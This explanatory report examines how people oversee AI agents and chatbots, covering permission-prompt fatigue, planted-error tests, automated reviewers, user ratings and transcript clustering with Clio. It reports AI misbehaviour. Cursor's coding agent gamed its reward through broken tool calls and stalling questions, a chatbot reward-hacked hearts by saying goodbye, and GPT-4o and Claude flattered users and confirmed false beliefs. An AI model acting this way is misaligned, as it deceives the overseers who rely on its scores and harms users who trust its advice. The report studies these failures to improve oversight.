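Fuller logs wouldn't help much where the prompt gave the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports about agents and people's files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever `setup.py` contains, so the user sees the file's name but not what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human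 Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed designs and found that most agents on the market have prompts of this kind, with a raw command on a single line.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) starts from the problem that a requested action sometimes doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and, twenty minutes later, asks to email a summary to a supplier. The request looks harmless to a user who has forgotten that the agent read the file, or who never knew because reading files doesn't trigger a prompt.

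### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses millions of interactions to study how people supervise the company's agents. The data come from two sources. In Claude Code, the company can follow a session from start to finish. In its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, it can examine individual tool calls from thousands of customers.

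Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. If this is right, people who turn off the approval prompts are still watching, and Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. Because Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from lighter rules, its inference should be examined closely, though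 not dismissed.

The shift is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. A new user can stop the agent by rejecting an action at a prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. Part of the rise from 5% to 9% may therefore be stops that would once have been rejections. We would need to count rejections and interruptions together to find out whether experienced users step in more often.

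The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings steered newcomers towards approving each step.

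Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing context in only about 3% of turns. In an unknown number of the other turns, the agent made a mistake that nobody noticed.

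Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among customers as good signs. Both could be, since the two figures measure different things in different groups. But interventions can become more or less frequent in a system that is working well, so the count has to be read alongside a second measurement. Anthropic reported one, the success rate, only for its staff.

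### How many actions had a person involved

Anthropic had Claude judge from context whether a person was involved in each of 998,481 randomly sampled API tool calls. In 73% of them, a person appeared to be involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

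Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a person's message can appear in the record only because the agent is moderating it.

The estimate could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's finished work before it goes out, which Anthropic can't see from the API. A bank whose employees check every letter an agent drafts could therefore count as having nobody in the loop. With possible errors in both directions, the true share of actions that someone reviews at any stage could be higher or lower than 73%.

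Anthropic cannot reliably group API calls into sessions. A hundred calls might come from a hundred short tasks or from one long one, and tasks with many steps are overrepresented in the sample. Anthropic would also miss a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary.

Anthropic also cannot always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Some of the riskiest groups of calls were attempts to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes many of these were security tests. It cannot tell whether the financial trades its model orders ever take place. So the 73% includes people supervising exercises as well as real work. The remaining 27% includes agents that run with nobody present.

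### Why a high approval rate says little about attention

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes this to "approval fatigue", the tendency to stop paying close attention after many prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a newer figure of 97%. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that a rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate can't show whether users considered a prompt before accepting it.

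Take an invented case in which two people each review the same 1,000 requests from an agent, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected (of 20) | 18 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected (of 980) | 52 | 69 |
| Requests approved (of 1,000) | 930 | 930 |
| Harmful requests approved | 2 | 19 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 5% |

Suppose an attentive reviewer and an inattentive one each see the same 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and each approves 93%. The inattentive reviewer does no better than someone who rejects 70 requests at random, who would stop 1.4 harmful ones on average. Someone reading the approval log can't tell which reviewer was attentive without working out which requests were harmful.

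The problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate of harmful requests:

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - d\,b - f\,(1-b)$$

When *b* is 2%, a reviewer who catches every harmful request has an approval rate only 2 percentage points lower than one who catches none, if *f* stays the same. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, the gap is a tenth of a point. Small differences in how people treat harmless requests easily hide a gap this size. Rejecting a command because you would rather run the tests later lowers the rate as much as rejecting one that would delete a database.

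A high approval rate limits how many harmful requests a reviewer could have caught. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer who rejected only 70 requests must have approved at least 30 harmful ones. But an investigator can draw this conclusion only with a reliable estimate of how many requests were harmful. If most prompts concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic thinks likely, an attentive reviewer should approve nearly all of them.

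Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests for individual actions. This shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they read plans more carefully, because a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A user might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong software library, but would rarely have a reason to object to running the tests.

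The rate also excludes actions that didn't trigger a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. So the people most tired of prompts may have given the fewest of the answers behind the 93% and 97% figures.

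### Better evidence of approval fatigue

Asking people is one alternative. Before testing a new permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed its 16 participants, all users of AI agents. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is tiny and was recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

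Even before AI agents, research from 2012 found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. Agents make many more requests. Some users face hundreds in a session, and those who switch to automatic approval often do so to avoid them.

Developers have responded by taking people out of routine approvals. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that the only alternative was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. A classifier now checks the riskier actions and blocks those it labels dangerous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than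 under the old default.

In the February study, users on automatic approval had usually changed a setting to get it. Many users will now be in auto mode because it is the default, so a rise in automatic approval after August 2026 can't be taken as evidence of growing trust or experience.

### What programmers miss while they are checking

Records of ordinary work rarely show whether the agent's output was right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding beforehand which outputs would be wrong. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, supervised a coding agent on short tasks in Python, which all of them knew at least slightly.

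Each participant had six tasks, two in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the agent's code was correct. In the second, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing it over. In the third, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples, and question the agent.

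In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and refunds. The silently defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Success varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into a single time slot.

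Few of the misses came from plain idleness. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory step. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far it got:

- in 40 cases the participant examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, rather than just rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code;
- in 35 of those, this produced evidence that could reveal the defect;
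- in 30 of those, the participant recognised the defect, and in 26 they fixed it.

Participants fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code without a targeted test. In five cases, a participant had the proof on the screen but didn't understand what it meant, which resembles the automation bias found in radiologists.

A manager reading an activity log would have seen checking in 65 cases. The researchers could tell which checks were useful because they knew what the defect was, but a supervisor reading an ordinary log doesn't know that.

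### Looking for signs of attention in the logs

Some traces differed between successes and failures. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, partly because those who found a defect then had to repair it. A short time on a task may be a useful warning, but the study can't show that making people spend longer would help them find more defects.

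People who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, although waiting for the agent to make a repair would look the same. Typing speed and cursor distance didn't distinguish success from failure. An employer who treats frequent typing as a sign of careful supervision could easily reward the wrong people.

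Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart and breathing. Across the whole group, those who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the differences shrank or reversed, so gaze was not a dependable sign of good supervision. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use, and none of the watch's measures reliably separated success from failure.

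Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. When people rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and were more likely to have caught the defect. The researchers learned little from comparing different people's ratings.

The samples are small, with only seven advanced programmers and 11 or 12 attempts at each silent defect. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, which one participant gave as a reason for not trying harder. The 39% therefore applies only to these six defects and 36 people, and an experienced team reviewing its own product might do much better. The gap between confidence and success is more convincing, since average confidence stayed around 4 out of 5 on every task while success ranged from 8% to 75%.

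### Planted errors as a test of supervision

A company can similarly test its reviewers with planted errors. Anthropic had an outside research firm run such a test on 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

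Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The low refusal rate is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because everyone faced a request they should have rejected. The decline fits approval fatigue, though the testers who answered the most prompts may have been those who read the least.

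Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, people had stopped only 6. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click OK every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the reviewer.

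The test comes from Anthropic, which was promoting the automated alternative. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. Anthropic reported how often the testers caught harmful commands but not how often they rejected harmless ones. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, where a careful reviewer may outperform both the testers and the classifier.

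Approval logs don't show how many harmful requests there were to catch, but planting errors supplies that number. Twenty planted commands would soon identify the inattentive reviewer in the invented example. An organisation can also compare reviewers at the start and end of a shift, or test which of two prompt designs leads people to catch more.

However, a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 60% of 20 planted errors, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, it is about 10. A company that plants one error in every 500 prompts, to avoid wasting people's time, needs 50,000 prompts to reach 100 errors. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would need about two working years to answer that many. At that rate, the method is much better suited to measuring a team than an individual. Planting errors more often would produce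 results sooner but make the test less like normal work.

People also behave differently once they expect a test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. One said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain some of the gain, but a firm that tells staff it plants errors could likewise end up measuring them when they are more careful than usual.

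That heightened attention may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the drop is weak evidence at most, but it gives little support to the idea that planting an occasional error keeps reviewers alert.

Which errors a company plants matters as much as how many. It would think its reviewers were good if it planted only faults like the ignored refund, and hopeless if it planted only faults like the merged classes. In either case, it would learn nothing about kinds of failure that nobody had thought to plant.

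Testing supervisors with planted errors also has practical dangers. A fake command can be designed to be harmless, but a planted bug in a program or a false finding in a patient's file must be removed before anyone relies on it, so someone has to check a secret list of what was planted. Staff may resent being tricked. If their pay or job depends on how many planted errors they catch, they can raise their score by rejecting anything slightly unusual, so the company has to count false alarms too.

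## What user ratings and reactions reveal about a model's behaviour

Users' ratings, edits and complaints give a chatbot's overseers good evidence of faults that annoy users, such as code that doesn't run, but poor evidence of faults that users enjoy. The main example of a fault users enjoy is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest.

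### Explicit and implicit signals

Users give an explicit signal when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, put a heart on an answer, or pick the better of two answers. They give implicit signals through what they do next, such as keeping the answer, editing it, rephrasing the question, or giving up and demanding to speak to a person.

Explicit signals, such as ratings and reactions, are fairly clear but rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one as they said goodbye. Heart counts therefore reveal little about how the chatbot handles other topics, such as tax questions.

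Implicit signals are plentiful but harder to interpret. Some hospitals use a language model to turn the transcript of a clinic visit into a draft note for the doctor. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, suggest that hospitals track how heavily staff edit such drafts, what share they accept and how often they escalate a case. They also suggest pooling signals from all tasks that draw on the same ability. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, clinic visits and discharge instructions. Staff flag missing information in each, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the flags, it finds that the model drops information when the input is too long, and it can fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

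A falling edit rate is as ambiguous as a falling override rate, and doctors also rewrite correct drafts because they prefer their own phrasing. Kellogg and colleagues' list of measures therefore includes having experts count the factual errors in a sample of outputs.

Acceptance rates can also mislead because they can rise when a model makes fewer suggestions, even if people accept no more of them. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, reported that a new version of its Tab model, which suggests code as people type, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. They had fewer bad suggestions to ignore, which is an improvement, but they didn't get 28% more useful code.

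### How reactions feed tests and training

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version of a model and compares their reactions, such as hearts. Random assignment means a large difference in hearts almost certainly comes from the model, not from differences between the users. The company can't learn from the test whether more hearts mean better answers.

Reactions can also shape the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users can't rate every practice answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what users would do. Han and colleagues trained one on a million past messages to predict hearts. They then trained versions of a chatbot on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, and tried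 out three of them on real users:

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row comes from users' habit of leaving a heart at the end of a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the high-weight version sometimes said it repeatedly while the user was still typing. Researchers call raising a score without doing what it was supposed to measure *reward hacking*.

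The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. Even so, a team that looked only at hearts would have released the version with the lowest helpfulness score.

Han and colleagues still consider hearts a good proxy for satisfaction. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and the reward model's predictions closely tracked actual hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. They recommend using it only alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

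Models can exploit implicit signals too. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the team originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

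Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so every attempt to game their feedback works like a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where people soon notice that the work isn't done, but much less so when a chatbot overpraises someone's business plan, because that person may not notice the flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ratings misled the company over an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

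Before launch, the model's results on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who chat with each model before launch to get a sense of its behaviour, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and decided to launch the model.

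The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman admitting that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

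The Decoder, citing a New York Times report, says that a candidate called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back to it more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both of them OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the judgment of people who had talked to the model.

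User ratings probably contributed to the model's flattery, though how much is unclear because OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the new reward. The ratings certainly helped to hide the problem. OpenAI used the same sort of user reaction to train the model and to check it, so any taste for flattery among users counted in the model's favour both times. A larger A/B test would have reduced the random error but not this bias, so it would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

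Real use also exposed the fault within days. OpenAI mentions early usage, internal signals and user feedback without specifying which was decisive, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* thanks everyone who spoke up. Complaints can reveal problems that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings miss, because a person who posts an absurdly flattering answer shows everyone what is wrong with it. But this fault was glaring, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. A milder fault, or one in a small company's chatbot, might have lasted much longer.

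OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Blocking launches on testers' judgement is probably the most useful of these changes, because a test for sycophancy would miss other faults that users like.

### Why users reward flattery

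Experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that users favour agreeable answers. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. The gap was the same in the study that used hypothetical situations and the one that used live conversations.

Honest answers can also be unpleasant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and in 3.6% of those with an ordinary one. Someone with a bad plan may benefit from losing confidence in it, but they are unlikely to give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

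*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not its effect on them. The researchers measured that effect by asking participants how far they felt in the right and whether they should apologise or change. A provider therefore can't assume that users who rate a chatbot poorly for objectivity are no longer swayed by it.

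### The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for cases in which people might be giving up their own judgement to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, with a tool that summarises conversations in groups so that researchers needn't read them. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they call "disempowerment":

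- *Reality distortion* means that the user comes to believe something false. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them.
- *Value judgement distortion* means that the user adopts moral judgements that aren't their own, for example by letting Claude decide whether a partner is "toxic".
- *Action distortion* means that the user acts against their own values, for example by sending a partner a break-up message that Claude wrote.

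One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated each kind of distortion in the rest as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic reports severe reality distortion in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

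These rates measure the potential for harm, because Sharma and colleagues could see what Claude wrote but usually not what the user valued, or what they believed and did afterwards. A person who asks Claude to write a break-up message may send it, rewrite it or decide not to break up. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user over time.

Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of actual harm: some users described acting on a false belief or regretted a message they had sent. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret taking advice have no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

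The figures for severe potential are less reliable. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could still rate a moderate case severe. If it wrongly marked 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported 0.076% for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn that their estimates aren't precise. The differences between topics are more convincing because they are large.

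### Ratings before and after people act

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This suggests that users didn't find these conversations unpleasant, though the researchers couldn't test how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

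The pattern changed where users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Approval was well below average for actual value judgement and action distortion, but remained above average for actual reality distortion. People who had come to believe something false were still pleased with the conversation, including some who had ended relationships or confronted others because of that belief.

The classifier recognised harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who have just written that are bound to give low ratings. Someone who sent Claude's message, damaged a friendship and never connected the two would not count as a case of actual harm. The low ratings therefore show that people who notice the harm dislike it, but not how many notice. They do not establish that ratings correct themselves once people live with the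 consequences of bad advice.

The high ratings could still do damage if developers trained on them directly. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to score up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts they had designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. A reward model of this kind seems to favour such answers less than raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it doesn't filter them out.

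### Who leaves a rating

People who rate answers are not a random sample of users. Anthropic points out that users are more likely to rate a conversation that stands out as very good or very bad, so its feedback data probably contain too many of both. Let *s* be the share of conversations that satisfy the user, *u* the chance that a satisfied user leaves a thumbs-up, and *v* the chance that a dissatisfied user leaves a thumbs-down. Then:

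$$\text{thumbs-up share} = \frac{s\,u}{s\,u + (1-s)\,v}$$

Suppose that 90% of conversations satisfy the user, and that 1 in 200 satisfied users leaves a rating, compared with 1 in 50 dissatisfied users. Then only 69% of ratings are thumbs-up. If the company makes the thumbs-up button more prominent and satisfied users become twice as likely to press it, the share rises to 82%, even though the satisfaction rate is still 90%.

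Trends in user feedback are also hard to interpret because what people choose to rate changes over time. In the feedback data, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. One possible reason is that Claude improved at ordinary tasks, so users had fewer failures to report. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are disempowering and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If better models cut those complaints to 100, the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of disempowering conversations stays the same. The rise also coincided with the release of new Claude models, and users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

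### Classifying the conversation itself

A provider can have a classifier check transcripts for a particular fault instead of asking whether users liked the answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) does this for sycophancy. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

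Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were only 12% of the total, but by these figures they made up about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and the user might well have given that answer a thumbs-up.

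Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic thinks Claude gives way under pressure because its training makes it helpful and empathetic. That may be right, but some of the gap may come from how Anthropic measured sycophancy. One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude could fail that criterion only when someone challenged it.

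Classification covers people who never rate anything, and it can be used to look for faults that users like. But it finds only the faults its designers thought to define. The classifier here was another Claude model, which might share some of the blind spots of the model it was evaluating, and staff checked only a small subset of its results by hand. The conversations they checked came from people who had used the feedback button, which shares the text with Anthropic, so the button is useful even when the rating is misleading.

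Anthropic also tested newer models on submitted conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, having the new model continue each one from partway through. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added training examples based on the ways people push back, but it can't say how much of the improvement came from those examples, because many other things changed between the two models. Because Anthropic deliberately chose difficult conversations, the test also doesn't measure how often the model is sycophantic in ordinary use.

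### Which faults users can notice

Whether ratings are any use depends on whether the user can see the fault, and whether they mind it:

| Fault | Can the user notice it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken code, an ignored instruction | Usually at once | Retries and edits |
| An invented source or a wrong date | Only if they know the subject or check | Experts checking a sample of answers |
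| Flattery or one-sided agreement | Sometimes, but many people like it | Classifying transcripts, expert testers |
| Bad personal advice | Later, if they connect it to the outcome | Interviews some weeks afterwards |
| Worse answers for one group of users | Hardly ever, since they see only their own | Comparing answers across groups |
| Unfair claims about someone outside the chat | Possibly, but they may welcome them | Classifying transcripts, complaints from the person affected |

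Users can also see faults where there are none. People tend to react badly to refusals, and Han and colleagues' reward model reflected this dislike even for appropriate refusals. A company that treated every thumbs-down as an error would train its chatbot to refuse less often, including when it should refuse.

Neither ratings nor transcripts record what happens after someone gets advice. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources, but it couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. It suggests interviewing people afterwards. Interviews would cover far fewer people than a classifier does, and participants would be self-selected, as people who leave ratings are, but they could say whether they followed the advice and what happened next.

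## How millions of conversations are summarised without people reading them

An AI provider can learn what people use its chatbot for without staff reading the conversations. A language model reads them instead, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. This works well for identifying which subjects are common, and it has exposed some organised abuse, but it is much less reliable for measuring how often something goes wrong.

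The best-documented tool of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024 to study conversations with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for building it: users tell chatbots private things, reading distressing material all day is hard on reviewers, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, but most of the research on it uses the old name.

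### One conversation's path through Clio

In an invented example, a woman tells Claude her name, the name of her bakery and the small town it is in. Her landlord wants 40% more rent, and she asks for a letter refusing politely. Clio would handle her conversation like this:

1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations, which happens to include hers.
2. Claude answers a set of questions about each conversation, such as what language it is in and what the user wants. Anthropic calls these attributes "facets". For the topic, a small, cheap Claude model writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out personal details: "The user wants a letter to a landlord objecting to a rent increase on a shop."
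3. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. The baker's numbers are close to those for a café owner's question about a lease, and far from those for a request to fix some code.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* points as centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the clusters settle.
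5. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description. The baker's cluster might become "Write letters about commercial rent and leases". Claude also arranges the clusters under broader headings, so this one might come under "Draft business correspondence".
6. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A cluster of 140 conversations from 120 accounts would probably stay, but one of 140 conversations from three accounts would not.
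7. A model checks the remaining titles and descriptions for private information, and Clio removes any cluster that fails.

An analyst then sees the cluster's title, description and size, and can look up details such as what share of it is in Spanish. Claude should have left out the baker's name and town when it wrote the summary. If either slipped through, the later steps are meant to catch it.

In symbols, k-means looks for centres $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that make the total squared distance from each embedding $e_i$ to its nearest centre as small as possible:

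$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert e_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

The analyst chooses *k*, the number of clusters, which can run to many thousands. A small *k* groups the baker with all kinds of letter writers, but a very large *k* may leave her cluster too small to keep. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

### How accurate Clio was in 2024

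Anthropic staff checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations covering several topics left some topics out. Staff also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Clio did worse on the kind of conversation that overseers most need to find, correctly matching 84% of a second set about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs. The researchers put this down partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material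 and partly to overlap between the topics.

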